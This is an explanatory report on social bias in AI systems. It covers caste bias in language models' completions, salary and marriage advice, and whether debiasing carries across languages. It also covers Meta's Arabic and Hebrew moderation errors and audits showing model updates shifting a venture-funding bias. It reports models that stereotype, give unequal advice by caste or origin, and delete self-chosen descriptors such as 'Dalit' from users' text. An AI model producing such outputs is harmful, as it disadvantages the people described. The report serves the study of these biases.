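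Caste triggered bias even when the text named it, unlike race in the earlier experiments on American models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 for openly stated caste and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.41, so their developers had apparently not finished correcting even this easier kind of bias. The closed models did better. With indirect clues, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15, although Vedula and colleagues tested the closed models on only 600 questions across all categories.

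The researchers also tried instructing the models to answer fairly, which reduced the open-weight models' average bias score from 0.31 to 0.13. Adding five worked examples reduced it to 0.06. With the examples, the scores for gender, region, religion and socioeconomic status all fell to 0.04 or less, but the caste score was still 0.23, and 0.56 in Llama 3.3 70B. The examples came from the same test, so some of the improvement probably reflects models learning that "unknown" is usually the expected answer. This makes the remaining caste bias more striking, because the same pattern could have helped with the caste questions.

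*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), a test by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, shows a different kind of failure. David Sathuluri gave Grok, Gemini and Claude the same prompts. One asked for the name of a person doing manual scavenging, the outlawed but persistent practice of clearing human waste by hand, and Grok offered "Ramesh Valmiki". Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" when asked to polish an email that began by introducing "Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher". Claude kept the word in one professional biography and removed it from another.

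Training a model to avoid mentioning caste would prevent some stereotypes but cause more of these deletions, which remove a description that people have chosen for themselves. Sathuluri gives examples but no rates, so the test shows that the models can do these things, but not how often they do.

### Advice on pay and marriage

Stereotyped completions matter more if they carry over into advice. Nair and colleagues wrote 39,150 prompts in which Indian technology workers ask what salary or pay rise to expect, what counter-offer to make or what to charge a client. Each set of prompts differs only in one detail about the person, chosen from 87 identifiers that include 24 castes. For two answers $x$ and $y$, the gap is

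$$\text{gap} = \frac{|x-y|}{(x+y)/2} \times 100\%.$$

If a model suggests 1.0 million rupees to one applicant and 1.2 million to another, the gap is 18 per cent. The average gap across nine models was 20.2 per cent. The table shows the gaps for five of these models in English and in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online.

| Model | Average gap, English | Average gap, Hinglish |
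|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.7% | 38.7% |
| Sarvam 105B | 39.8% | 36.0% |

These figures combine caste with religion, region, gender, disability and urban or rural location, and location produced the largest gaps for most models. They also average the size of the differences regardless of direction, so a model that gives erratic answers will have a large average gap even if it favours no group.

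Nair and colleagues measured how consistently each model ranked the same identities, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between prompts) to 1 (the same order every time). Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, at 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish, while Sarvam and DeepSeek were among the least. Sarvam, the Indian-built model, had the largest gaps between identities, but much of that may be instability across prompts. Claude's smaller gaps more often disadvantaged the same people.

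Marriage is a harder case because the models' answers might be accurate. Naik and colleagues took real profiles from the matrimonial site Shaadi.com, varied the caste and income, and asked five families of models to rate each match for social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility. Same-caste matches scored up to about 30 per cent higher than inter-caste ones. Ratings fell the further apart the two castes were in the hierarchy, and Dalit candidates received an additional penalty.

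Inter-caste couples in India do face family opposition and sometimes violence, so a low rating for "social acceptance" could be defended as an accurate description of society. But a matchmaking service that used these ratings to decide which profiles to show would help maintain the pattern it was predicting. As with the hospital score that predicted cost, accuracy is a defence only if the service should act on what the ratings predict.

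### Does a correction in English hold in other languages?

The best sign that providers' corrections depend on language comes from a comparison of English and Swahili. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) sent 4,900 matching pairs of prompts to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. But the results did not always favour English. The rate of stereotypes shifted by up to 12 percentage points on some subjects, and Gemini's share of neutral answers doubled in Swahili.

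Results in Indian languages are similar. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models in 12 of these languages and concluded that safety training does not carry over reliably from English. Such comparisons can't separate the effect of a correction from differences that existed before it, so researchers have to measure the same model before and after the correction.

*Open-DeBias* (2025) describes adding small trainable components to XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, and training them on the English BBQ. On questions in Korean, which the training had not included, the model's average accuracy on ambiguous questions across nine categories rose from 52 to 87 per cent. Religion had the lowest final accuracy, at 62 per cent, up from 44.

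Accuracy also rose from 57 to 83 per cent on questions where the text states the answer. The original model was evidently poor at the task, so the gain reflects both reduced bias and better reading. The American test covers all nine categories. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a correction for age or disability can transfer from English to Korean, but it does not show whether this would work for a category that exists only in the second country.

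Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for the neurons, or single units in a model, that produce bias. They raised each neuron's activity from zero to its normal level in small steps and measured how much this widened the gap between the probability of the stereotyped answer and that of the other answer. Then they switched off the neurons that contributed most. The scores below are averages over English, Chinese, German and Filipino.

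| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The same intervention helped German most in Llama and Gemma but least in Olmo, where it helped Filipino and Chinese most. English and Chinese tended to share more of these neurons than English and Filipino did, which suggests that a correction developed in English alone would miss more of the bias in Filipino than in Chinese. Low scores call for some caution, because a damaged model that answered at random would also score zero.

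In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained the model Aya Expanse, one language at a time, to answer "unknown" instead of repeating stereotypes about nationalities and regions, then tested it in ten languages, including Hindi. Removing a stereotype in English did not always remove it in Hindi. When they trained the model to forget facts instead, the effect stayed largely within the training language, and grammatical similarity between languages best predicted how far it spread. Forgetting in Hindi also damaged the model's general command of Farsi more than its command of Hindi.

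A correction can also target what the languages have in common. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, used translated TED talks to build a shared numerical representation in which sentences with the same meaning lie close together, whatever their language. Existing debiasing methods transferred significantly better between languages when applied to this representation. The four languages were English, French, German and Dutch, which are far closer to each other than English is to Tamil.

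None of these experiments corrects caste bias in English and then measures it in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali, so any conclusion about India is an inference. Some transfer is likely, but a provider that has checked only the English answers has no good reason to assume it.

### Why corrections weaken, and why tests can mislead

The most obvious cause is a shortage of training text. A model learns less about a language it has rarely seen, and may store its associations in that language separately, as the results for Filipino suggest. Preference training adds to the imbalance if most of the answers people compare are in English.

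The way models split up words may also contribute. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which developers derive from the most common sequences of letters in the training data. A common English word is often a single token, while a Tamil or Bengali word may need several. A correction that relies on recognising an English word must then work on a longer and less familiar sequence in those languages. The experiments above don't isolate this effect, which would be hard to do because languages with little training text usually need more tokens per word too.

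More local data can narrow the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes an unsafe-text filter trained on data in English and ten Indian languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.891 on users' messages in English and averaged 0.879 on those in the Indian languages. But a filter catches only the kinds of text labelled unsafe in its training data, so it may miss a polite sentence that gives an engineer the surname Sharma and a cleaner the surname Valmiki.

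Part of an apparent difference between languages can come from how the test was translated. *Bhaiya* in Hindi and *anna* in Telugu both mean "brother" but have different social connotations, which a literal translation loses. *PBBQ* (2025) reports that the researchers who made the Korean version of BBQ found machine-translated questions inadequate. Tomar and colleagues translated their questions by machine, translated them back into English and compared the two English versions. One annotator per language then corrected the questions that had changed too much.

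Bhatnagar's *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026), which tested models in six languages used in India, shows the effect of weak translation. Among the open models, bias was highest in Bengali, at 1.46, compared with 1.40 in English and 1.30 in Hinglish. Reviewers also agreed least about the quality of the Bengali translations. These differences in bias are so small that the ranking could easily reflect the wording of the questions.

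Finding enough people to check the material is difficult. Vedula and colleagues recruited 100 annotators from around the world to confirm which clues suggest an age, religion or other group, but only ten in India for the caste clues. Some researchers avoid the shortage by scoring in English. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025), a study of bias in South Asian languages, translated the models' answers into English before evaluating them, which risks losing the nuances under study.

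Governments have run larger exercises with native speakers. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together participants from nine Asian countries, including India, to provoke biased answers from four models. They recorded more biased answers in regional languages than in English, though the count depends partly on how many attempts they made in each. In 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, published a joint test of two models in ten languages, including Telugu. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. People who spoke the languages also checked an AI grader's verdicts, and disagreed often enough that the network advised keeping human reviewers. The test covered subjects such as privacy and crime, not social bias, so it supports using native speakers but does not measure caste bias.

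### Can testers ever list every local category?

Providers can object that testing market by market would never end. India has thousands of sub-castes, and *RupeeBias* uses only 24 caste identifiers. Other countries have their own divisions by clan, region or accent. Any list will also leave out prejudices that few people report. Tomar and colleagues collected stereotypes through an open online form, which drew 241 responses, and kept only those that at least three people had mentioned.

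The length of the list of groups would matter less if a general correction also worked for groups not on it. *Open-DeBias* offers some evidence that it can, because the model also improved on categories left out of its training. But in *ImplicitBBQ*, the instructions and examples that nearly eliminated four other biases left a substantial caste bias. A provider could not have learned this without testing for caste specifically.

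An incomplete list can also be useful. A provider could start with the groups that Indian law already identifies as having the strongest claim to protection, then add others as users report problems. The bigger obstacle may be that nobody has to pay for the work. Sathuluri points out that India has no binding requirement to audit AI systems for caste bias. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments of deployed systems across the Global South in a decade. The three academic audits they found in India all concerned commercial face or speech services. They argue that the expertise would develop if funders required and paid for evaluation.

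Testers can also misjudge what counts as bias within a category. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) presents a method that corrects caste bias while a model is generating text, and reports lower bias scores for several models. One of its examples of a harmful answer completes a sentence about who "constituted the nobility in India" with "Kshatriyas". The sentence dubiously attributes their position to physical power, but Kshatriyas were by definition the rulers and warriors. A model that learned to avoid the word there would make the same kind of mistake as Gemini did with its images of German soldiers.

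The missing experiment is a test of whether a correction made only in English also reduces caste bias in other languages. A provider could run the caste questions in *BharatBBQ*, about 31,000 across eight languages, before and after such a correction at fairly low cost. It would also need some unpublished questions, in case the model's training data included the public ones.

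## Facebook and Instagram moderation in Arabic and Hebrew

When a moderation system works badly in one language, the platform deletes harmless posts by people who use that language or leaves up threats against them. Both happened on Facebook and Instagram in May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas. An outside review found that Meta had wrongly removed too much content in Arabic and left up too much in Hebrew. Meta has since reported completing most of the recommended fixes, but its progress reports contain no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well the fixes worked.

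### From a post to a penalty

Meta's moderation usually starts with a classifier, a model that scores how likely each post is to break a particular rule, such as the ban on hate speech. If the score is above a high threshold, the system removes the post automatically. Less certain cases and posts that users report can go to human reviewers, whom Meta assigns by language. Other software removes copies of pictures and videos that staff have already judged. According to Human Rights Watch's *Meta’s Broken Promises* (2023), Meta says its automated tools find over 90 per cent of violations before any user reports them.

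Many reviewers work for outside contractors. *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a Center for Democracy & Technology study (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), draws on interviews with moderators who had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, or one every 30 to 40 seconds in an eight-hour shift.

When Meta removes a post, it usually adds a strike to the user's account. As strikes accumulate, Meta can make the account harder to find, show its posts to fewer people or stop the user from posting. The penalties are especially harsh under the policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, which in 2021 banned praise of groups that Meta classed as terrorist. Meta cancels the strike if the user appeals and wins, but a mistaken strike stays on the account if the user doesn't appeal.

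### The review of May 2021

In September 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear appeals against its decisions, asked for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content "without bias". Meta hired the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which interviewed Meta's staff and affected people, and examined individual removals and internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine. BSR published its conclusions in September 2022.

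BSR had far more access than most outsiders get, but it had no fixed standard to test against. The Board had not defined bias, and nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules. BSR judged Meta's data too unreliable to publish and wrote that its conclusions should not be considered an audit. The review is therefore evidence of the direction of the errors and their probable causes, but not of their size.

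Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Like Amsterdam's false positive share, this measure counts mistakes per person, so if Arabic speakers posted more about the conflict, they would have had more posts wrongly removed even if the system were equally accurate in both languages. BSR acknowledged that it could not adjust for differences in how often each group broke the rules.

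In Hebrew, Meta's main failure was leaving up content that broke its rules. BSR based this finding on internal documents and interviews because Meta had no specific measure of the violations it missed. Meta also made the opposite mistake in each language. It left up Arabic posts that praised Hamas or incited violence against Israelis, and it wrongly removed some Israelis' posts.

The causes that BSR identified are stronger evidence than the per-user comparison. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the fighting. The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect than for more common ones. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) had already reported this weakness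 in Arabic moderation, based on leaked company documents. Hebrew reviewers rarely had this problem, because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in one country.

The two Arabic problems probably reinforced each other. Meta trained its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so a reviewer who mistook a Palestinian expression for a threat taught the classifier to make the same mistake. As with the hospital score that predicted cost, a model can match its labels well and still misjudge what it was built to assess.

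Other causes had little to do with language models. The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in both languages. An employee of one contractor, working from a US government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a blocklist. This hid it from search results, although people were using it extensively to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites.

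Meta's policy on dangerous organisations itself caused unequal treatment. Meta based it partly on US terrorism law, and official terrorist lists focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. The policy also made no exception for praising what Hamas did as the government of Gaza. Even a classifier that enforced the policy without error would have penalised Palestinians more often than Israelis.

### Intended and unintended bias

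BSR found no evidence of intentional bias, which it defined as deliberately treating some people differently, either in Meta as a whole or among individual employees. It did find several instances of unintentional bias, which results from rules that look neutral or that the law requires.

Critics rejected the distinction between intended and unintended bias. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), human rights groups welcomed the review but accused Meta of "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians. BSR's evidence does not support the claim that Meta did this deliberately. But the longer a company knowingly leaves an unequal effect in place, the less it can excuse that effect as unintended. Intent also makes no difference to someone who has lost an account, and several of the repairs would be the same in either case.

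### One threshold, two classifiers

Applying the same threshold everywhere treats people equally only if the classifiers are equally good. In the invented example below, each classifier checks 10,000 posts, of which 500 break the rules.

| | Better classifier, 80% threshold | Weaker classifier, 80% threshold | Weaker classifier, 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 400 | 250 | 400 |
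| Rule-breaking posts left up | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| Harmless posts removed | 50 | 250 | 900 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 11% | 50% | 69% |

At the same threshold, the weaker classifier removes five times as many harmless posts and also misses more of the harmful ones. Half of the posts it removes are harmless, so its score of 80 per cent does not mean an 80 per cent chance that a post breaks the rules. Lowering the threshold lets it catch as many harmful posts as the better classifier, but it then removes 900 harmless ones. A language with no classifier, like Hebrew in 2021, would have no automatic removals of this kind, whether correct or mistaken.

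Penalties based on repeated strikes magnify the difference between the two classifiers. Suppose that errors strike at random, nobody appeals, and a user writes 100 harmless posts. At the 80 per cent threshold, the user has about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least two strikes from the better classifier and a 74 per cent chance from the weaker one. In February 2023 Meta changed its Facebook rules so that posting restrictions begin at the seventh strike instead of the second. Even with the weaker classifier, this user has less than a 2 per cent chance of reaching seven strikes.

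A more lenient penalty can therefore prevent much of the harm from a poor classifier, even if the classifier itself doesn't improve. The benefit is smaller in practice because mistakes repeatedly affect the journalists and activists who write most about a conflict, and the platforms still remove the wrongly flagged posts.

### What Meta did with the recommendations

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its first response, Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten fully and four partly, and said it would assess whether six others were feasible. It declined the remaining one, which was to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. The table follows five of the recommendations through the later updates by Meta (2023), Meta (2024) and Meta (2025).

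| Recommendation | First answer, 2022 | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Continue work on Hebrew classifiers | Accepted, and one launched | Complete, 2023 |
| Assess a classifier for specific Arabic dialects | Accepted | Complete, 2023, with a plan to identify dialects instead |
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect | Feasibility under assessment | Complete, launched November 2024 |
| Make terrorism-policy penalties proportionate | Feasibility under assessment | Complete, 2024 |
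| Count attacks by the group they target | Feasibility under assessment | No further action, 2025 |

In its final update, in December 2025, Meta counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented, although it defined "complete" to include partial implementation. It counted four recommendations as already met by September 2022.

The recommendation on a dialect classifier counts as "complete" because BSR had asked Meta only to assess the idea, which it did. Meta then decided to add software that recognises Palestinian Arabic, but recognising the dialect does not mean the software can judge whether a sentence in it is hostile. The software helps to find the right reviewer for a post, and does nothing directly for posts that a classifier removes without human review.

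Sending posts to the right reviewers could eventually help the classifiers too, because better decisions make better training labels. Meta did not launch its dialect system, which it said required a fundamental change to how its moderation worked, until three and a half years after the 2021 fighting. The company said it expected fewer errors but gave no figures from before or after the launch, and it did not mention retraining the classifiers on the new decisions.

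Meta also changed its terrorism policy. From 2024 it banned "glorification" rather than "praise" of listed groups, allowed more discussion of subjects such as elections and human rights, and stopped giving strikes for some unclear references. These changes dealt with a cause of unequal treatment that retraining would not have removed.

### How well did the Hebrew classifier work?

Meta marked the Hebrew classifier complete in September 2023. The next month, after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that some of Meta's tools lacked enough Hebrew data to work effectively (Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz, 2023, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*). Meta's progress reports gave evidence that the classifier had been launched, but not that it was accurate.

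The accuracy of Meta's moderation in Hebrew remains unclear. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* excerpts an August 2024 Guardian report on internal documents, which showed that Meta had no "policy precision" measure for enforcement in Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several ways of measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors. Both accounts may be correct, since staff can check samples without producing a figure comparable to the Arabic one. A fair comparison of the two languages needs such a figure.

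### Lower thresholds after October 2023

When hostile comments on Instagram surged after the attack, Meta made the quickest correction available and lowered the level of certainty its system needed to suppress a comment. The threshold was normally 80 per cent. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, relaying the Journal's report, says that Meta lowered it to 40 per cent for several countries in the region, and then to 25 per cent for the Palestinian territories alone.

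Muslim employees objected that this contradicted Meta's public promise to apply its rules equally. A spokesperson answered that more comments from the Palestinian territories had broken the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. This explanation is coherent, because a weaker classifier or a larger number of violations would leave more hostile comments visible at the same threshold. But in equalising what readers saw, Meta made writers' harmless comments more likely to be hidden. The third column of the worked example shows how often this can happen when the classifier is weak.

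According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, Meta told the Board that it had lowered classifier thresholds for content from both Israel and Gaza, in all languages, and it had not restored them by 11 December 2023. The Board's summary lists hate speech, incitement, bullying and graphic violence among the classifiers affected. Meta withheld strikes for some automatic removals to limit the damage from mistakes.

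The hospital case shows how automated steps can compound an error. In November 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed it as too graphic. The user appealed, and the system automatically rejected the appeal because the classifier had scored the post as highly likely to break the rules. Meta restored the video, with a warning screen, only after the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board also overturned the removal of a post about hostages whom Hamas had taken from Israel, so the errors affected both sides.

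Human Rights Watch collected a much larger set of cases. It asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of censorship of any viewpoint on the conflict, and judged 1,050 of the reports to be justified. Of these, 1,049 concerned peaceful support for Palestinians and one concerned support for Israel. Because people chose whether to report, Human Rights Watch cautions that the cases may not represent the overall pattern. Most of the posts were in English, so poor handling of Arabic dialects cannot explain most of the cases. More likely causes are the terrorism policy, the lower thresholds and automated tools that misread context. Meta told the organisation that its temporary measures could inadvertently limit "harmless or even helpful content".

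### The change of direction in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would loosen its hate speech rules and require more certainty before removing a post. Its automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting.

Raising the thresholds, which Meta had lowered in October 2023, means fewer wrongful removals and more missed violations. The effect on the two languages is harder to predict. Terrorism remained a priority for automation, so enforcement of the policy that affected Palestinians most would change little. Moderation of less severe hostile speech would depend more on user reports in both languages, as it had in Hebrew before Meta built a classifier.

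Meta's critics have increasingly complained about content it fails to remove. The joint letter *Israel and Palestine* (ARTICLE 19, October 2024) criticised both the excessive removal of content about Palestine and the failure to moderate hostile speech in Hebrew. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, has since argued that Meta's platforms have become "mechanisms for dehumanization, incitement, and violence".

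Meta could have tested part of that claim by counting attacks according to the group they target, but it dropped the idea in 2025, citing limited resources and other priorities. BSR had recommended the count partly because Meta could not say whether antisemitic posts had increased in May 2021. Without the count, both Jewish and Palestinian users lack basic evidence about whether Meta protects them.

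### What four other languages show

Elswah and colleagues looked for similar problems in the Maghrebi Arabic dialects of North Africa, Kiswahili in East Africa, Tamil in South Asia and Quechua in the Andes. Over 18 months they surveyed 562 frequent social media users, interviewed 69 people, including moderators and company staff, and held discussions with 39 language technology experts. The study covers several platforms, not just Meta's.

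Companies have repeatedly mismatched reviewers and dialects. They assigned posts from the Gulf to Tunisian moderators, and Kenyans handled most of the Kiswahili content from Tanzania, partly because contractors wanted to avoid getting visas for foreign staff. A few Quechua speakers had to cover very different varieties of the language. Some Tamil moderators received posts machine-translated into English without being told the original language.

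The direction of the errors varies much more. In the survey, 58 per cent of Tamil users said that a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 42 per cent of Quechua users, 41 per cent of Maghrebi Arabic users and 22 per cent of Kiswahili users. These answers cannot show how many removals were mistakes, and local partner organisations distributed the survey, so the sample may not be typical. But some people posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often failed to moderate it. When a company underinvests in a language, it can remove too much because its classifier is poor or too little because it has no classifier, as had already happened with Arabic and Hebrew.

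Better reviewers also cannot enforce a rule that does not exist. Tamil users complained that platforms left up caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States did not list caste as a protected characteristic. American bias tests also omitted caste, so they missed caste prejudice in chat models.

### Why Meta cannot simply add more data

To retrain a classifier on more posts in a dialect, someone has to find those posts and label them. Suppose that one post in 500 breaks the hate speech rules and a developer wants 2,000 examples. Annotators would have to read about a million randomly sampled posts. At 800 a day, this would take one person 1,250 working days, or about five years. The developer could save time by having the existing classifier pick likely candidates, but that would tend to leave out the kinds of hate speech it already misses.

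Annotators also need to know the dialect. Elswah and colleagues found that companies had hired too few annotators who knew North African dialects, which made the labels inconsistent and biased. Researchers working on Kiswahili often relied on students or AI tools. Much of the available Tamil text comes from government documents and classical literature, while people online mix Tamil with English and write it in Latin letters. Labels also go out of date as users invent ways around the filters, such as using a watermelon emoji to mean Palestine.

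Meta attributed the difficulty with Hebrew to classifiers needing large amounts of data, which less widely spoken languages do not supply. The number of speakers does not fully explain the shortage, since Tamil has about 80 million speakers and the Maghrebi dialects about 100 million, yet both lack good training data. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts working on the same four languages and looked for systemic causes beyond the shortage of data. Investment is one of them. Elswah and colleagues report that local researchers have built datasets and tools for these languages, but that few companies seem to use them.

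Large language models may reduce the need for training examples. At an event that Jewish Insider (2026) covered in April, a Meta representative said that the machine learning of about two years earlier had needed "a ton of data", whereas newer models can analyse context on their own. Developers would still need correctly labelled posts to test such a model in each dialect, since the language models that Törnberg tested in early 2026 were more likely to call a text toxic if it was in African American English. By the time of Elswah and colleagues' study, some companies were using automated systems, including language models, to moderate Quechua, and one machine-translated posts into Spanish for review. Many of the linguists and developers who heard about this were surprised, because they did not think the technology was ready.

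## Language models rented from a provider: how long an audit stays true

Meta could decide for itself when to change its classifiers. Many organisations now use rented language models to make decisions about people. Their software sends a question to the provider's servers and gets an answer back. The provider chooses when to update, replace or withdraw the model, so an audit can go out of date even if the organisation changes nothing.

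In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) audited the same decision three times over 13 months. The models favored founders from famous universities throughout, but the size of that preference changed. A year after the first round, only one of the four models was still available in the same way.

### One pitch, 216 founders

In each request, Facchini told the model that it was an experienced venture capitalist and described a founder raising money for a language-learning tool. The model had to decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names represented women and men of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. The founder had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, or at a less prestigious university in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Facchini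 presented each of the resulting 216 founders to each model 25 times, making 5,400 requests per model.

The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. The second, a year later, covered the only one of those still available, the four successors and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026 Facchini tested six models on six different pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 requests.

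The main result is the elite premium, the extra money that founders from the three famous universities received. Facchini gives it in euros and as an effect size:

$$d = \frac{\text{average for elite founders} - \text{average for the others}}{\text{standard deviation of the amounts}}.$$

The standard deviation measures how widely the amounts vary. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

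### Two ways for an audit to expire

Facchini uses the term "version drift" for cases where the model stays the same but the provider serves it differently, for instance with new safety filters, default settings or hardware. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Product drift happens when the name comes to refer to another model, or to none. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An organisation that had audited Gemini 3.7 Flash in September was using Gemini 3.8 Flash by mid-October, under the old name.

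The best-known precedent comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The researchers gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to reason step by step about whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June. The June version called nearly every number composite, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without the instruction to reason, the March version had scored only 60 per cent, so most of the drop came from the June version not following that instruction. GPT-3.5 improved on the same test, from 50 to 76 per cent.

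Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 had become less likely to answer sensitive questions, though they did not measure bias between groups. A change like that can alter the result of a bias test even if the model's biases stay the same. Some updates change a model's answers less. Facchini cites a later study in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers on 18 biases in managers' decisions.

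### What happened to the four models

Together AI, a company that hosts open models, removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its shared service on 14 May 2026. Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411 on 31 May, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. That left OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Facchini had requested by a dated name meant to fix the version.

GPT-4.1's elite premium fell from €16,950 to €12,966, or from an effect size of 0.47 to 0.37, and was 0.38 five weeks later. Other effects changed more. In 2025 the model gave founders with French names more than those with White American names (effect size 0.30), but a year later this advantage was gone.

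There is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weak evidence about which effects changed. The fall in the elite premium is statistically significant if every request counts as a separate piece of evidence. But all the requests share the same 36 names, so a stricter test is whether the changes would hold for other names too. On that test, no single change was significant after correction for testing nine effects, although the nine were jointly significant ($p = 0.005$). The stricter test could reliably detect a change in the elite premium only if it was about 0.18 or larger, so it would probably have missed a real change of 0.10.

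In the 2025 round, Facchini's software did not store the name of the model that answered, so the program code is the only evidence that it was GPT-4.1. The prompts in the two rounds were identical to the character, so a change in wording cannot explain any difference in the results.

### The successors

| Provider | Premium, model of 2025 | Effect size | Premium, successor in 2026 | Effect size |
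|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €16,950 | 0.47 | €24,987 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | 0.42 | €21,051 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | 0.24 | €75,055 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | 0.23 | €19,691 | 0.51 |

Every successor favoured elite founders, but whether it did so more or less than its predecessor often depends on whether the auditor looks at the premium in euros or the effect size. Mistral's premium fell by 18 per cent while its effect size more than doubled, because the newer model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's premium rose while its effect size fell. The choice of measure mattered in the same way in Amsterdam.

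In joint tests of the nine effects, each successor differed from its predecessor. On the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained statistically significant after correction for all 36 comparisons in this part of the study. Only the two OpenAI models were compared on the same day, which avoids mixing the change of model with a year of other changes.

The bias toward elite founders also took a different form in DeepSeek's successor. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the newer one 33 points more often. Among founders who got any money, the gap in amounts shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by two thirds. Facchini cites research that found a similar shift in ride-hailing. After the platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, drivers stopped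 discriminating when they accepted rides and discriminated by cancelling them instead.

In the October round, Facchini tested whether the premium depended on the business by adding five pitches, including accounting software, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the premium varied a good deal between pitches even within one model, by a factor of 2.7 for Mistral's.

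### Can a bias outlast the evidence for it?

According to Facchini, models from different companies share many biases because they learn from similar data, and newer models inherit those biases. But an audit describes one model on one date. An organisation using the model can't tell from its answers whether the provider has changed it, and no contract that Facchini examined requires the provider to tell anyone. The organisation therefore has to account for a system it doesn't control, using evidence about a version that may no longer be in use.

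The result of 33 out of 36 is weaker evidence for the first step than it appears. Facchini chose the elite premium partly because it was large and present in all the models, which makes its persistence less surprising. Biases chosen at random might not last as well, and GPT-4.1's preference for French names apparently did not. Facchini also worked out the theory after seeing the first two rounds, and only the prediction about the six pitches came before the data that tested it.

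The premium may not be a bias, because a degree from Oxford might help predict a founder's prospects. Facchini does not call the premium unfair, and university is not a protected characteristic in discrimination law. The results for sex are more relevant to that law. All 16 runs on the original pitch favoured women, with effect sizes from 0.07 to 0.54. The results for origin are much less reliable, because each group had only three names per sex and nobody checked whether people would read the names as intended.

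Ordinary variation between runs is another problem. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, under the same name and settings, and this change passed the strict test. Anthropic may have altered how it served the model, or the model may vary that much between runs. Facchini repeated each run only once and cannot tell which. If the cause was ordinary variation, the September figure was stated too precisely from the start, and the remedy would be to spread an audit over several days.

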